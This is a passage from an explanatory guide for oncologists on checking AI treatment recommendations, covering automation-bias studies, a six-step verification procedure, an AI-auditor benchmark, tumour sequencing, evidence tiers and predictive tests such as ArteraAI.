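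The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The false label led doctors to withhold a useful drug from many patients, and seeing the results did not correct their belief that the groups differed.

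In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and they rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 when the correct answer was zero. An oncologist who tries an unconventional drug on a few patients is in a weaker position than these doctors, because the results take months to appear and there may be no similar untreated patients for comparison. The oncologist therefore has to check the recommendation before treating anyone.

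The task was artificial, and the doctors had no information about the patients beyond the label. The experiments also had no group who received the same labels from a human, so they do not show how much of the effect was specific to AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired doctors' diagnoses about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In the first of the two drug experiments, doctors' general attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how they used the drug, which suggests that scepticism about AI offers little protection.

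AI can also mislead specialists in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so the study shows that specialists are susceptible but doesn't measure how often AI misleads them in practice.

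Experience did more to help readers resist the AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). When the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable with and without AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

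Time pressure can worsen overreliance on AI. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments, experts who had been right on their own followed the AI to a wrong answer. When they were short of time, they relied on the AI more and their errors were larger. An oncologist who receives an unexpected recommendation shortly before seeing a patient would do better to postpone the decision, if the cancer allows it.

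Training does not fully protect against this either. Sánchez reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the effect.

### The opposite error: ignoring good advice

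Doctors can also reject advice that would have helped. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The trial report suggests that doctors might have dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, or might have prompted the model poorly, but the trial did not test either explanation.

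In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in simulated medical emergencies, 12 participants ignored the AI's recommendations. Several thought the advice lacked nuance, and one surgeon objected that many such decisions depend on values rather than data. These can be good reasons to reject advice, although the surgeon's point applies to some treatment choices more than others. Whether a drug interacts with a patient's medication is a factual question, but whether two extra months of life with severe fatigue are worthwhile is for the patient to decide.

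Clinicians who write their own plan before seeing the AI's proposal may be reluctant to change it, because people tend to defend what they have written down. They should therefore check their plan as carefully as the AI's proposal and record why they accepted or rejected the proposal. Neither "the AI recommended it" nor "we don't usually do that" is a sufficient reason.

### Leaving the choice to the patient

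In *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 204 American oncologists between November 2022 and July 2023. One question described an AI model, approved by the Food and Drug Administration, that selected a different regimen from the one the oncologist had planned. The most common response, from 75 oncologists (36.8%), was to present both options and let the patient decide.

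Presenting both options to the patient is a poor default because it asks them to settle a dispute about evidence. The oncologist can read the trial, check the tumour's genetic report and recognise a drug interaction, but most patients can't. It also implies that the doctor considers both options reasonable, even if nobody has checked the AI's recommendation. Patient A could conclude that chemotherapy and encorafenib are both accepted ways to prevent the cancer from returning.

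In the survey by Hantel and colleagues, 51 of the 148 oncologists who thought patients did not need to be able to explain a decision model would still have left the choice to the patient. Hantel and colleagues call such responses "sometimes paradoxical". Some respondents may have pictured a full discussion ending in a recommendation, which would be more defensible. The question also concerned an approved model, and a doctor has even less reason to present a general-purpose chatbot's answer as an equal alternative.

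Patients should choose between the options that have passed these checks, according to how they weigh longer life, side effects and time in hospital. A later section on consent covers what they need to know about the AI's part in the decision.

### Six checks, in order

The following procedure is a practical suggestion based on known failures of AI systems, and it has not been validated. It starts with the patient's facts because an error in them undermines every later step.

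1. Are the patient facts correct and complete? The clinician compares what the AI received with the original pathology, genetic and scan reports and the current medication list. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, treat four facts as critical: the stage, the performance status, previous treatment and confirmation of the biomarker. Failure looks like a recommendation for a stage or mutation that the patient does not have, or a firm answer when one of these facts is missing. A negative genetic result also needs care. As Rosbach and colleagues explain, a test can miss an alteration if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

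2. Does the answer survive repeated runs and rewording? The clinician enters the same text in several new conversations, then rewords the question neutrally without naming the proposed drug. Failure looks like a different main treatment when the facts have not changed. It can also look like the same treatment when a decisive fact has changed, for example if the model still recommends a BRAF inhibitor after the clinician removes the BRAF mutation. Three runs are a modest test: a model that proposes a departure half the time will propose it three times in a row in one case out of eight. A consistent answer can also be consistently wrong.

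3. Do the cited studies exist, and do they support the claim? The clinician finds each paper in a medical database and reads the relevant results, because an AI's summary may repeat the original mistake. The obvious failure is a reference that does not exist. Less obvious ones include a real title attached to invented findings, a laboratory experiment presented as evidence from patients, and a disease control rate reported as a response rate. If the answer has no references, the clinician has to find the evidence independently before giving it any weight.

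4. Did the studies include patients like this one? The comparison covers the type and stage of cancer, the biomarker, previous treatments and performance status. Failure looks like a result from metastatic disease applied after curative surgery, or a result from fit patients applied to someone who spends most of the day in bed. A mismatch does not always rule out a treatment. Hussain and colleagues cite registry studies in which about 40% of myeloma patients would not have qualified for the phase III trials behind their treatments. The clinician has to judge whether the difference is likely to change the benefit or harm. With a predictive model, the same question applies to its training data. Only 27.9% of the oncologists surveyed by Hantel and colleagues were confident that they could judge how representative such data were, so many would need help from the developer or a statistician.

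5. Is there a contraindication or interaction? The clinician, ideally with a pharmacist, compares the proposal with the drug's prescribing information, the patient's organ function and everything the patient takes, including supplements. Failure looks like a standard dose for someone with poor kidney function, or a drug that becomes toxic in combination with a current medicine. The standard treatment needs the same check, because a contraindication to it may be the best reason for a departure.

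6. Which guideline version did the AI use? The clinician asks for the publisher, version, date and section, then opens the current guideline and finds the passage. Failure looks like a withdrawn option, an outdated recommendation presented as current, or a passage written for another group of patients. An answer that says only "according to guidelines" also fails, because the clinician can't verify it.

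The implications of a failed check depend on which check failed. If the facts were wrong, the clinician corrects them and asks again. If the AI's answer is unstable or cites an invented reference, it does not count as evidence, though real studies may still support the treatment. A contraindication counts against the treatment itself, whatever the quality of the AI's answer. If the guideline was out of date, the current version may strengthen or weaken the case for the treatment.

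### Using another AI to do the checking

A busy clinician might ask a second AI to review the first one's recommendation. Ashrafi and colleagues tested language models in this role. Their benchmark, OpenMTB-Audit, contains 500 invented cases of non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. Each pairs a patient summary with a proposed drug, and the model has to give the proposal one of four labels:

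- Supported: the evidence fits the tumour's alteration and the disease, and the necessary facts are available.
- Partially supported: the treatment has a sound rationale, but something about the patient, such as poor performance status or extensive earlier treatment, means that an oncologist must review it first.
- Unsupported: the evidence does not fit the alteration or the cancer.
- Insufficient information: a critical fact is missing, so nobody can yet judge the proposal.

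The correct label for 60 cases was "partially supported". The researchers tested GPT-4o with four different prompts, each of which defined this label, and the model applied it correctly to at most one of the 60 cases per prompt. The smaller GPT-4o mini labelled at most ten correctly.

The errors went in both directions, although Ashrafi and colleagues call this "over-refusal". When the prompt included a step-by-step checklist, GPT-4o classified 31 of the 60 proposals as supported and 29 as unsupported. Wrongly classifying a treatment as supported could let it proceed without the review it needs, while wrongly classifying it as unsupported could rule out a treatment that might help.

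The models were much better at catching gross errors. GPT-4o correctly rejected all 60 proposals in which the drug did not match the alteration, and at least 59 of the 60 in which the evidence came from a different cancer. It was less reliable when a critical fact was missing, choosing "insufficient information" in 3 to 35 of 60 cases, depending on the prompt.

A single overall score can hide these weaknesses. One version of GPT-4o scored 90.9 out of 100 on the researchers' safety measure but gave the correct label in only 55.4% of cases. The measure gave most weight to not approving unsupported treatments, so a model could score well while mislabelling many reasonable ones.

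Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The cases were synthetic, without the contradictory notes and missing reports found in real records. For comparison, the researchers built a rule-based program that labelled 91.2% of all cases correctly and missed only four of the 60 partially supported ones. However, the same team wrote the program's rules and the benchmark's correct answers from the same evidence base, which favoured the program. When the researchers removed five genetic profiles from that evidence base, the program's accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 47.9%. It still caught every unsafe proposal the researchers had defined, but it labelled treatments it had previously supported as "insufficient information".

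Even specialists disagree about which label some cases should get. Two oncologists independently reviewed 50 cases, many chosen because they were difficult. One agreed with the benchmark every time, and the other agreed in 34 cases. The second agreed with only one of the ten "insufficient information" labels, often because the genetic evidence seemed sufficient without the performance status or treatment history. The two agreed on almost all of the clearly unsupported proposals.

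A second AI may therefore help spot a wrong drug or evidence from the wrong cancer. It is a poor substitute for a clinician when a proposal has some supporting evidence but its suitability depends on the patient's condition, as is often true of reasonable departures from standard treatment.

### Patients A and B

Patient A's oncologist first writes down a plan to give three to six months of a fluorouracil-type drug with oxaliplatin, aiming for cure. The plan would change if a scan showed distant spread or if either drug were contraindicated.

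Suppose the prompt gave patient A's stage and BRAF mutation but omitted the operation. The oncologist adds it and asks again in five new conversations. The AI now recommends chemotherapy in three and still recommends encorafenib in two. The original recommendation therefore depended partly on the omission, and the AI's answer varies even when the prompt includes the operation.

The answers in favour of encorafenib cite BREAKWATER, a real trial, but its result applies to the full combination in metastatic disease, not to encorafenib alone after surgery. The oncologist cannot assume that a combination that delays the growth of metastatic cancer will prevent a recurrence.

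The oncologist also checks for reasons to avoid the chemotherapy. Some people have little of the enzyme that breaks down fluorouracil, which can make normal doses fatal, and oxaliplatin can worsen existing nerve damage. A has neither problem. Finally, the oncologist checks the plan against the current colon cancer guidelines. Unless they contain something unexpected, the oncologist keeps the original plan and records the reasons for rejecting the AI's proposal.

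For Patient B, the oncologist writes down a clinical trial if one is available and supportive care otherwise. The AI's answer calls the cancer "platinum-sensitive" but omits that it later grew during treatment with oxaliplatin. With this fact added, all five new answers still propose olaparib, but two warn that resistance to platinum may extend to olaparib. The growth on oxaliplatin therefore weakens the case for olaparib.

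The AI cites the phase II trial of olaparib and gives a response rate of 74%. The trial is real, but 74% is the disease control rate, and the response rate was much lower. The patients also had various DNA-repair faults, so B's oncologist needs the separate results for patients with BRCA2 mutations and for those whose cancer had grown on platinum. The AI also mentions the woman with the long response to olaparib, but her case doesn't show how many similar patients failed to benefit.

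B is taking the antibiotic clarithromycin for a chest infection. Clarithromycin blocks an enzyme that breaks down olaparib, which would raise B's olaparib levels. The oncologist would need to change the antibiotic or wait until the course ends before starting olaparib. The oncologist would also need to check B's kidney function, because cisplatin can damage the kidneys and the dose of olaparib depends on how well they work.

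Finally, the AI relied on the 2022 ESMO guideline, so the oncologist checks the 2025 update. If the update has not withdrawn the option, B's proposal comes closest to "partially supported", because the oncologist still has to judge how much the cancer's growth during oxaliplatin treatment matters.

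## Whether the tumour's genome and the patient's data justify the departure

A genetic finding can justify a departure from standard treatment when the tumour really carries the alteration and the proposed drug has helped people with that alteration in the same kind of cancer. Facts about the patient can also justify one, usually because they rule out the standard drug or change its dose. An AI answer may shorten either argument to a phrase such as "BRCA2-mutated, so olaparib", and the oncologist then has to check the full argument against the laboratory's report and the trials.

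### Reading a sequencing report

Laboratories sequence a tumour by reading the DNA in a biopsy or blood sample and listing its variants, the places where it differs from a reference sequence. Germline variants are inherited and present in every cell, while somatic variants arise during life, in the tumour. Many laboratories sequence only the tumour sample, which contains both kinds, so a suspected inherited variant needs a separate test on healthy tissue, usually blood or saliva. The result also matters to the family. Each of Patient B's children has a one in two chance of having inherited the BRCA2 mutation, which raises the risk of several cancers.

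The report also grades how likely each variant is to damage the gene, from benign to pathogenic. Variants of uncertain significance fall in the middle because there isn't enough evidence either way. BRAF V600E is a single, specific change with a well-known effect, whereas BRCA2 is a long gene in which thousands of different variants occur, many of them harmless. A BRCA2 variant of uncertain significance is therefore no reason to give olaparib, and an AI that receives only the words "BRCA2 variant" can't tell whether the variant is pathogenic.

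The allele fraction is the share of DNA copies at a given position that carry the variant. It depends on tumour purity, the share of cells in the sample that are cancerous. Suppose 60 of 100 cells are tumour cells, each with a mutation on one of its two copies of a gene. The sample then holds 200 copies, 60 of them mutated, so the expected allele fraction is 30%. If B's tumour has lost its healthy copy of BRCA2, each of the 60 tumour cells has only one copy, a mutated one, and each of the 40 normal cells has one mutated and one healthy copy. That makes 100 mutated copies out of 140, or 71%.

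| Variant | Expected fraction, 60% tumour cells | Expected fraction, 20% tumour cells |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired, on one of the tumour's two copies | 30% | 10% |
| Inherited, healthy copy still present in the tumour | 50% | 50% |
| Inherited, healthy copy deleted in the tumour | 71% | 56% |

When a sample contains few tumour cells, the last two rows are too close to tell apart reliably. A fraction far below the expected value suggests that only part of the tumour has the mutation. If BRAF V600E appeared at 5% in a sample with 60% tumour cells, only about one tumour cell in six would carry it, and a drug aimed at it would spare the rest.

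One working copy of BRCA2 is usually enough to repair DNA, so it matters a great deal whether the tumour has lost one copy or both. Jonsson, Bandlamudi and colleagues (2019), in *Tumour lineage shapes BRCA-mediated phenotypes*, found that breast, ovarian, prostate and pancreatic tumours in people with inherited BRCA mutations had usually lost the second copy. In most other cancers, the inherited mutation often seemed to play no part in the disease. Bile-duct cancer is not one of these four, so the loss of both copies in B's tumour is an important point in favour of olaparib.

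Blood tests can detect fragments of tumour DNA in the circulation without a biopsy, including DNA from several metastases at once, but some tumours release too little to detect. The surgical specimen is the right sample for Patient A, whose tumour has just been removed, because a blood test that found no BRAF mutation would be very weak evidence that the tumour lacked one.

Blood tests can also find mutations that don't come from the tumour. As people age, some of their blood-forming cells acquire mutations and multiply, a process called clonal haematopoiesis, and DNA from these cells ends up in the same sample. Jensen and colleagues (2021) found such mutations in DNA-repair genes in 7 of 69 men with advanced prostate cancer. A doctor could have mistaken them for tumour mutations and prescribed a PARP inhibitor such as olaparib. Sequencing the patient's white blood cells alongside the plasma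 identifies most of these mutations.

The age of the sample matters most after several treatments. A mutation that drives the cancer from the start, such as BRAF V600E, usually persists. But each treatment kills the cells that are sensitive to it and leaves the resistant ones to grow. If B's report is based on a biopsy taken at diagnosis, it describes the tumour as it was before cisplatin and oxaliplatin.

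Some AI systems infer a genetic feature from how the tissue looks under a microscope instead of sequencing it. The review *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* concludes that inferring DNA-repair defects from slides remains investigational and cannot replace validated testing. When an AI proposes a drug based on an inferred biomarker, clinicians need to test for that biomarker in the laboratory before they consider the drug.

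### Evidence tiers

Once the finding is secure, the oncologist needs to know how well it predicts that a drug will work. Three grading systems are in common use: ESCAT, which is ESMO's scale; OncoKB, a database run by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center; and the AMP/ASCO/CAP system, from American societies of molecular pathologists, oncologists and pathologists. Their grades correspond roughly as follows.

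| Evidence for the match | ESCAT | OncoKB | AMP/ASCO/CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better outcomes in trials, approval or guideline support, in this cancer | I | 1 or 2 | I |
| Clinical activity in this cancer, size of benefit unknown | II | 3A | I or II |
| Benefit shown only in another cancer | III | 3B | II |
| Laboratory evidence | IV | 4 | II |
| Tumours shrink, but patients gain no meaningful benefit | V | No equivalent | No equivalent |

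ESCAT adds a tier X for alterations with no evidence, and OncoKB has separate levels, R1 and R2, for alterations that predict resistance. The AMP/ASCO/CAP tiers also cover variants that help with diagnosis or prognosis, so a variant can be tier I without supporting the use of any drug.

A tier applies to a specific combination of alteration, drug and cancer, and it can change if any of the three changes. For example, the review *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnostics* reports that PARP inhibitors lengthen progression-free survival in metastatic HER2-negative breast cancer when the patient has an inherited BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation. After surgery for high-risk early disease of the same kind, a year of olaparib lowers the risk of recurrence. These results put the combination at the top of the scales. In bile-duct cancer, the evidence for using the same drug against the same mutations comes largely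 from cancers of other organs, so the combination is rated lower, at ESCAT III and OncoKB 3B.

The labels on the two scales are easy to confuse. ESMO's guideline grade for olaparib in bile-duct cancer, V, B, is on the scale described earlier, where V is the weakest evidence. On ESCAT, V means that the drug shrinks tumours without helping patients. If an AI summary cites "level V evidence" without naming the scale, readers can't tell which is meant.

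The tiers also provide little information about stage. A laboratory report on Patient A's tumour may well print "Level 1: encorafenib plus cetuximab" beside BRAF V600E, and the label would be accurate for metastatic colorectal cancer. A language model given the label without its indication could produce the proposal that A's oncologist received. SAFIR02-BREAST and similar trials have tested the separate question of whether patients whose drugs match a high-tier alteration do better than others.

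### BRAF V600E in melanoma and colorectal cancer

A drug that works in one cancer can work poorly in another with the same mutation. Chapman, Hauschild and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Survival with Vemurafenib in Melanoma with BRAF V600E Mutation*, reported that the BRAF inhibitor vemurafenib shrank tumours in 48% of melanoma patients, compared with 5% for chemotherapy. When Kopetz, Desai and colleagues (2015) gave vemurafenib to 21 people with metastatic colorectal cancer and the same mutation, only one had a tumour that responded.

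A feedback loop explains why blocking BRAF works less well in colorectal cancer than in melanoma. Mutant BRAF activates the protein MEK, which activates another protein, ERK, which makes the cell grow. Active ERK also restrains EGFR, a receptor on the cell's surface that can start the same signal from further upstream. When a drug blocks BRAF, ERK activity falls and EGFR is no longer restrained, so it sends growth signals that bypass BRAF. This protects colorectal cancer cells, which usually have plenty of EGFR, but not melanoma cells, which have little.

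Prahallad, Sun and colleagues (2012) switched off genes one by one in colon cancer cells that were resistant to vemurafenib, and found that silencing EGFR made the cells sensitive to the drug. In mice, vemurafenib and an EGFR inhibitor together suppressed tumours that neither drug controlled alone.

That suggested a combination, which the phase III BEACON trial tested in 665 people whose BRAF V600E colorectal cancer had grown after one or two earlier treatments. They received encorafenib with cetuximab, which blocks EGFR; those two drugs with the MEK inhibitor binimetinib; or cetuximab with chemotherapy. BREAKWATER, described earlier, tested encorafenib and cetuximab with chemotherapy as first-line treatment.

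| Cancer with BRAF V600E | Treatment | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Vemurafenib alone | 48% |
| Colorectal, previously treated | Vemurafenib alone | 5% (1 of 21) |
| Colorectal, previously treated (BEACON) | Cetuximab and chemotherapy | 2% |
| Colorectal, previously treated (BEACON) | Encorafenib and cetuximab | 20% |
| Colorectal, previously treated (BEACON) | Encorafenib, cetuximab and binimetinib | 27% |
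| Colorectal, first line (BREAKWATER) | Standard chemotherapy, with or without bevacizumab | 40% |
| Colorectal, first line (BREAKWATER) | Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy | 61% |

The BEACON figures come from its updated analysis and the BREAKWATER figures from its first. Response rates from different trials are not strictly comparable, because first-line patients respond more often to almost any treatment. In BEACON, median survival was 9.3 months with either combination and 5.9 months with cetuximab and chemotherapy. Adding binimetinib raised the response rate but did not lengthen survival, so the two-drug combination became the usual choice.

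In 2022, American regulators approved another pair of drugs, dabrafenib and trametinib, for previously treated BRAF V600E solid tumours of almost any origin. They expressly excluded colorectal cancer because it is intrinsically resistant to BRAF inhibition.

#### Patient A

The AI proposed encorafenib alone for Patient A, which leaves out the drug that blocks the feedback loop. If A had metastatic disease, this would already be close to the second row of the table. The proposal also leaves out chemotherapy. In BREAKWATER, patients who received encorafenib and cetuximab without chemotherapy had a median progression-free survival of 6.8 months, about half the 12.8 months for those who received all the drugs. The investigators stopped enrolling the group without chemotherapy early, so the comparison is informal.

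A does not have metastatic disease, and a drug's success in metastatic disease has not reliably predicted benefit after surgery for colon cancer. Cetuximab, the clearest example, helps selected patients with metastatic colorectal cancer. But in N0147, a large randomised trial in stage III colon cancer, adding it to adjuvant chemotherapy did not help even patients without KRAS mutations, who were expected to benefit. About 72% of these patients were alive and disease-free at three years with cetuximab, compared with 75% without it.

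The idea of giving a BRAF inhibitor after surgery is reasonable. In stage III melanoma with a BRAF V600 mutation, a year of dabrafenib and trametinib substantially lowers the risk of relapse. But BRAF inhibitors work in melanoma without an EGFR blocker, and the evidence does not carry over to A for the reason shown in the table. A's tumour genome is a reason to ask about a trial that adds targeted drugs after chemotherapy, but not to replace the chemotherapy with encorafenib.

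### BRCA2 loss, olaparib and platinum

Patient B's proposal has a sounder biological basis. DNA breaks constantly, and an enzyme called PARP helps repair breaks in one of its two strands. Olaparib blocks PARP and traps it on the DNA. When the cell copies its DNA, the trapped enzyme causes more serious damage, including breaks through both strands. B's normal cells still have one working copy of BRCA2, which helps them repair this damage accurately. A tumour cell with no working BRCA2 relies on less accurate repair, accumulates errors and dies.

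*Neoadjuvant PARP inhibitor scheduling in BRCA1 and BRCA2 related breast cancer* describes PARP inhibitors as exploiting a DNA-repair deficiency. It reports the results of PARTNER, a British trial that randomised patients to chemotherapy with or without the PARP inhibitor olaparib before surgery. Among those with inherited BRCA mutations, 25 of 39 on olaparib (64.1%) and 30 of 43 without it (69.8%) had no invasive cancer left at surgery. Yet three years later, an estimated 96.4% of the olaparib group and 80.1% of the group without it were free of the events the trial counted, such as recurrence or death. The groups were small, and the difference in relapse-free survival (96.4% against 87.9%) could easily be due to chance.

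PARTNER also tested olaparib in 559 people with triple-negative breast cancer and no inherited BRCA mutation. According to *The PARTNER trial of neoadjuvant olaparib with chemotherapy in triple-negative breast cancer*, 51% of patients had no invasive cancer at surgery with olaparib and 52% without it, and survival did not differ significantly. The drug's value depends on the repair defect, as the biology predicts. Even in patients with the defect, the benefit was hard to demonstrate alongside carboplatin, a platinum drug that exploits the same weakness.

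B's progression on platinum matters because of that shared weakness. Cisplatin and oxaliplatin attach to DNA and cause damage that cells also need BRCA2 to repair. Shrinkage on platinum shows that a tumour's DNA repair is faulty. If the tumour later grows during platinum treatment, it may have regained the ability to repair DNA.

One way this happens is through a reversion mutation. Cells read a gene's letters in groups of three, so a mutation that deletes one letter garbles everything after it. A second mutation that inserts a letter nearby puts the remaining groups back in order, and the cell makes a working BRCA2 protein again. Platinum kills the cells without the second mutation, and olaparib then fails because the surviving cells have working BRCA2.

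Tumour cells can also become resistant to platinum while keeping the BRCA2 defect, by taking up less of the drug or neutralising it before it reaches the DNA. Such cells could still be sensitive to olaparib, so progression on platinum is a warning sign of olaparib resistance but does not prove it.

Fong, Yap and colleagues (2010) measured the overlap in 50 patients with ovarian cancer, most of them with BRCA mutations, who took olaparib. They counted patients as benefiting if their cancer responded on scans or by a blood marker, or stayed stable for at least four months. By that measure, olaparib benefited 69% of patients with platinum-sensitive cancer, 45% of those whose cancer had returned within six months of platinum, and 23% of those whose cancer had grown during platinum treatment, a group of only 13. POLO, the trial that supported olaparib in pancreatic cancer with inherited BRCA mutations,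 avoided the problem by admitting only patients whose cancer had not grown during at least 16 weeks of platinum chemotherapy. B's oxaliplatin treatment would not have met that requirement.

#### Patient B

If B stopped cisplatin at six months, as is common, and was on durvalumab alone when the cancer began to grow at eight months, that growth is not evidence of cisplatin resistance. The growth during FOLFOX three months later is the concern, because FOLFOX includes oxaliplatin.

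A new biopsy or a blood test could look for a reversion mutation. Finding one would be a strong reason not to give olaparib. A negative result would be mildly encouraging, since the tests miss some reversions and other forms of resistance exist. A molecular tumour board can help interpret the result. Without a test result, olaparib is a reasonable hypothesis for B because the tumour has lost both BRCA2 copies, but the chance of benefit is probably well below the figures for platinum-sensitive cancers.

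### Facts about the patient

Patient data more often give clinicians a reason to avoid a drug than to use one, and avoiding a drug requires different evidence. Clinicians do not need a randomised trial to know that a patient whose kidneys have failed should avoid a drug that damages kidneys, but choosing what to give instead is difficult.

Inherited differences in drug metabolism are the clearest example. The DPYD gene encodes the enzyme that Patient A's oncologist checked before giving fluorouracil. People with no working copy of the gene should avoid fluorouracil and capecitabine, and those with one usually start at about half the dose. Henricks, Lunenburg and colleagues (2018), in *DPYD genotype-guided dose individualisation of fluoropyrimidine therapy*, tested 1,103 Dutch patients before treatment and found that 85 (8%) carried one of four known variants. Doctors reduced the starting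 dose for these carriers.

Carriers of the best-known variant, DPYD\*2A, had 1.31 times the risk of severe side effects of non-carriers when given reduced doses, compared with 2.87 times in earlier patients given full doses. Only 16 people in the trial had this variant, and lower doses did not help every type of carrier equally. The four variants are best studied in people of European descent, so a normal result does not guarantee that the enzyme works.

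Patient A's DPYD test was normal. If it had shown no working copy of the gene, leaving out the fluorouracil-type drug would have been right, and the AI's proposal would have been partly justified. That result would still not have supported choosing encorafenib, because a contraindication to one treatment is not evidence for another.

Drug interactions can have the same effect as a gene variant. Brivudine, an antiviral used for shingles in several European countries, disables the enzyme that DPYD encodes, and patients have died after taking it shortly before or during fluorouracil treatment. Patients who have taken brivudine need to wait at least four weeks after the last dose before starting fluorouracil. Oncologists would not dispute this short departure from the usual schedule.

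Organ function often changes the dose by a formula. For carboplatin, doctors choose a target exposure, written as an AUC, and calculate:

dose in mg = target AUC × (kidney filtration rate in ml/min + 25)

PARTNER used a target of 5. At that target, a patient whose kidneys filter 90 ml a minute would receive 575 mg, and one whose kidneys filter 40 ml a minute would receive 325 mg. Both doses are standard, but an AI that compared only the milligrams might flag the second as too low. The usual olaparib dose is 300 mg twice a day, and the American prescribing information lowers it to 200 mg twice a day for patients with moderately reduced kidney function.

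Performance status affects how far trial results apply to a patient. Most trials of intensive chemotherapy admit people who are at ECOG 0 or 1, and patients who spend most of the day in bed (ECOG 3) tend to suffer more from it and gain less. A targeted drug can sometimes be justified in patients too frail for chemotherapy. Inoue and colleagues (2009) gave gefitinib, which blocks EGFR, to 30 people with EGFR-mutated lung cancer, most of whom were too unwell for chemotherapy. Tumours shrank in 66% of them. A strong biomarker in the right cancer supported that departure, and a frail patient whose tumour is only weakly matched to a drug lacks that support.

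Earlier treatment can permanently rule out a drug. Oxaliplatin causes nerve damage that builds up with each cycle, and doxorubicin's damage to the heart limits how much a person can receive in a lifetime. A patient's past doses and side effects are often recorded in old letters rather than in the summary someone gives an AI.

### Prognostic and predictive models

AI models that analyse a patient's data may produce a score instead of naming a drug. What the score can justify depends on whether it is prognostic (forecasting the patient's outcome) or predictive (forecasting a treatment's effect). The invented figures below illustrate the difference by giving the number of people per 100 whose cancer spreads within ten years.

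| Test result | Without treatment | With treatment | People spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic test: low risk | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Prognostic test: high risk | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Predictive test: negative | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Predictive test: positive | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Treatment lowers the risk by a third in both groups identified by the prognostic test, but it works in only one of the groups identified by the predictive test. A prognostic test can still affect the decision, since some people would decline a treatment that meant months of side effects for a 2 in 100 chance of benefit. But a high-risk result on that test is no reason to think that the patient needs a different drug.

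In colon cancers with intact mismatch repair, Patient A's mutation, BRAF V600E, is associated with a worse outcome after surgery. The association shows that A's risk is higher than average, but not that encorafenib would lower it. An AI might nevertheless argue from it that standard chemotherapy is not enough.

UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026) reports that the radiation oncologist Jason Efstathiou, speaking at a conference on advanced prostate cancer, said a biomarker should change treatment only if it changes the estimated benefit, the harms or the patient's preference enough to alter the decision. He also distinguished four things a test might do: give the same result when repeated, predict the patient's baseline risk, predict the difference a therapy makes, and improve outcomes for patients whose doctors use it. A test can do the first two without doing the others.

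### The ArteraAI prostate test

There is unusually good evidence that the ArteraAI Prostate Test predicts benefit from hormone treatment. This treatment lowers or blocks male hormones and can cause fatigue, hot flushes and loss of sexual function. Spratt, Tang and colleagues developed and validated the test's model with data from 5,727 men in five phase III trials (*Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, 2023).

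They kept one trial, RTOG 9408, aside for validation. It had randomised men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone treatment, so the researchers could compare the two treatments within each group that the model picked out. The review *Catalyzing Precision Medicine* gives the results for distant metastasis:

| Model result | Men | Hazard ratio with hormone treatment | 95% confidence interval |
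|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 (34%) | 0.34 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| Negative | 1,051 (66%) | 0.92 | 0.59 to 1.43 |

A significant result in one group but not the other is weak evidence on its own that the treatment works differently in the two groups, because this pattern can arise by chance when it works equally well in both. Comparing the two hazard ratios directly is a better test. A rough calculation from their intervals suggests that a gap this wide would occur about once in a hundred times if the treatment effect were the same in both groups. The interval for the negative group is also compatible with a reduction of about 40% in the rate of metastasis, so a negative result makes benefit less likely without excluding it.

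The outcome a model was trained to predict also matters. Hormone treatment may delay a rise in PSA, the blood marker for prostate cancer, in men whose cancer would never have spread. As Efstathiou warned, a model trained to predict metastasis may not predict earlier events such as a rise in PSA.

Related versions of the test serve different purposes. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on randomised trials to predict who benefits from long rather than short hormone treatment. According to UroToday, in a trial comparing 28 months of treatment with 4, men with a positive result had fewer metastases on the longer course, and men with a negative result had no clear benefit. *Biomarkers in prostate cancer*, a statement from a German radiation oncology society, lists a study of 318 men in which a high score was associated with 2.33 times the risk of metastasis. All the men in that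 study were due to have long-term hormone treatment, so the result is prognostic and cannot show who needs the treatment.

The NCCN guideline gave the test a category 2A recommendation in 2024, according to Targeted Oncology, and UroToday reports that the 2026 guideline also includes it. A clinician who omits short-term hormone treatment because of a negative result therefore has some guideline support. It is still unclear whether using the test improves outcomes. A 2026 review, *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, calls AI tests of this kind promising but not fully ready for deployment, because the studies often reanalyse old trials and may not reflect how ordinary hospitals prepare and scan tissue. Several of the test's developers, including some of those listed by Spratt and colleagues, work for Artera, the company behind it.

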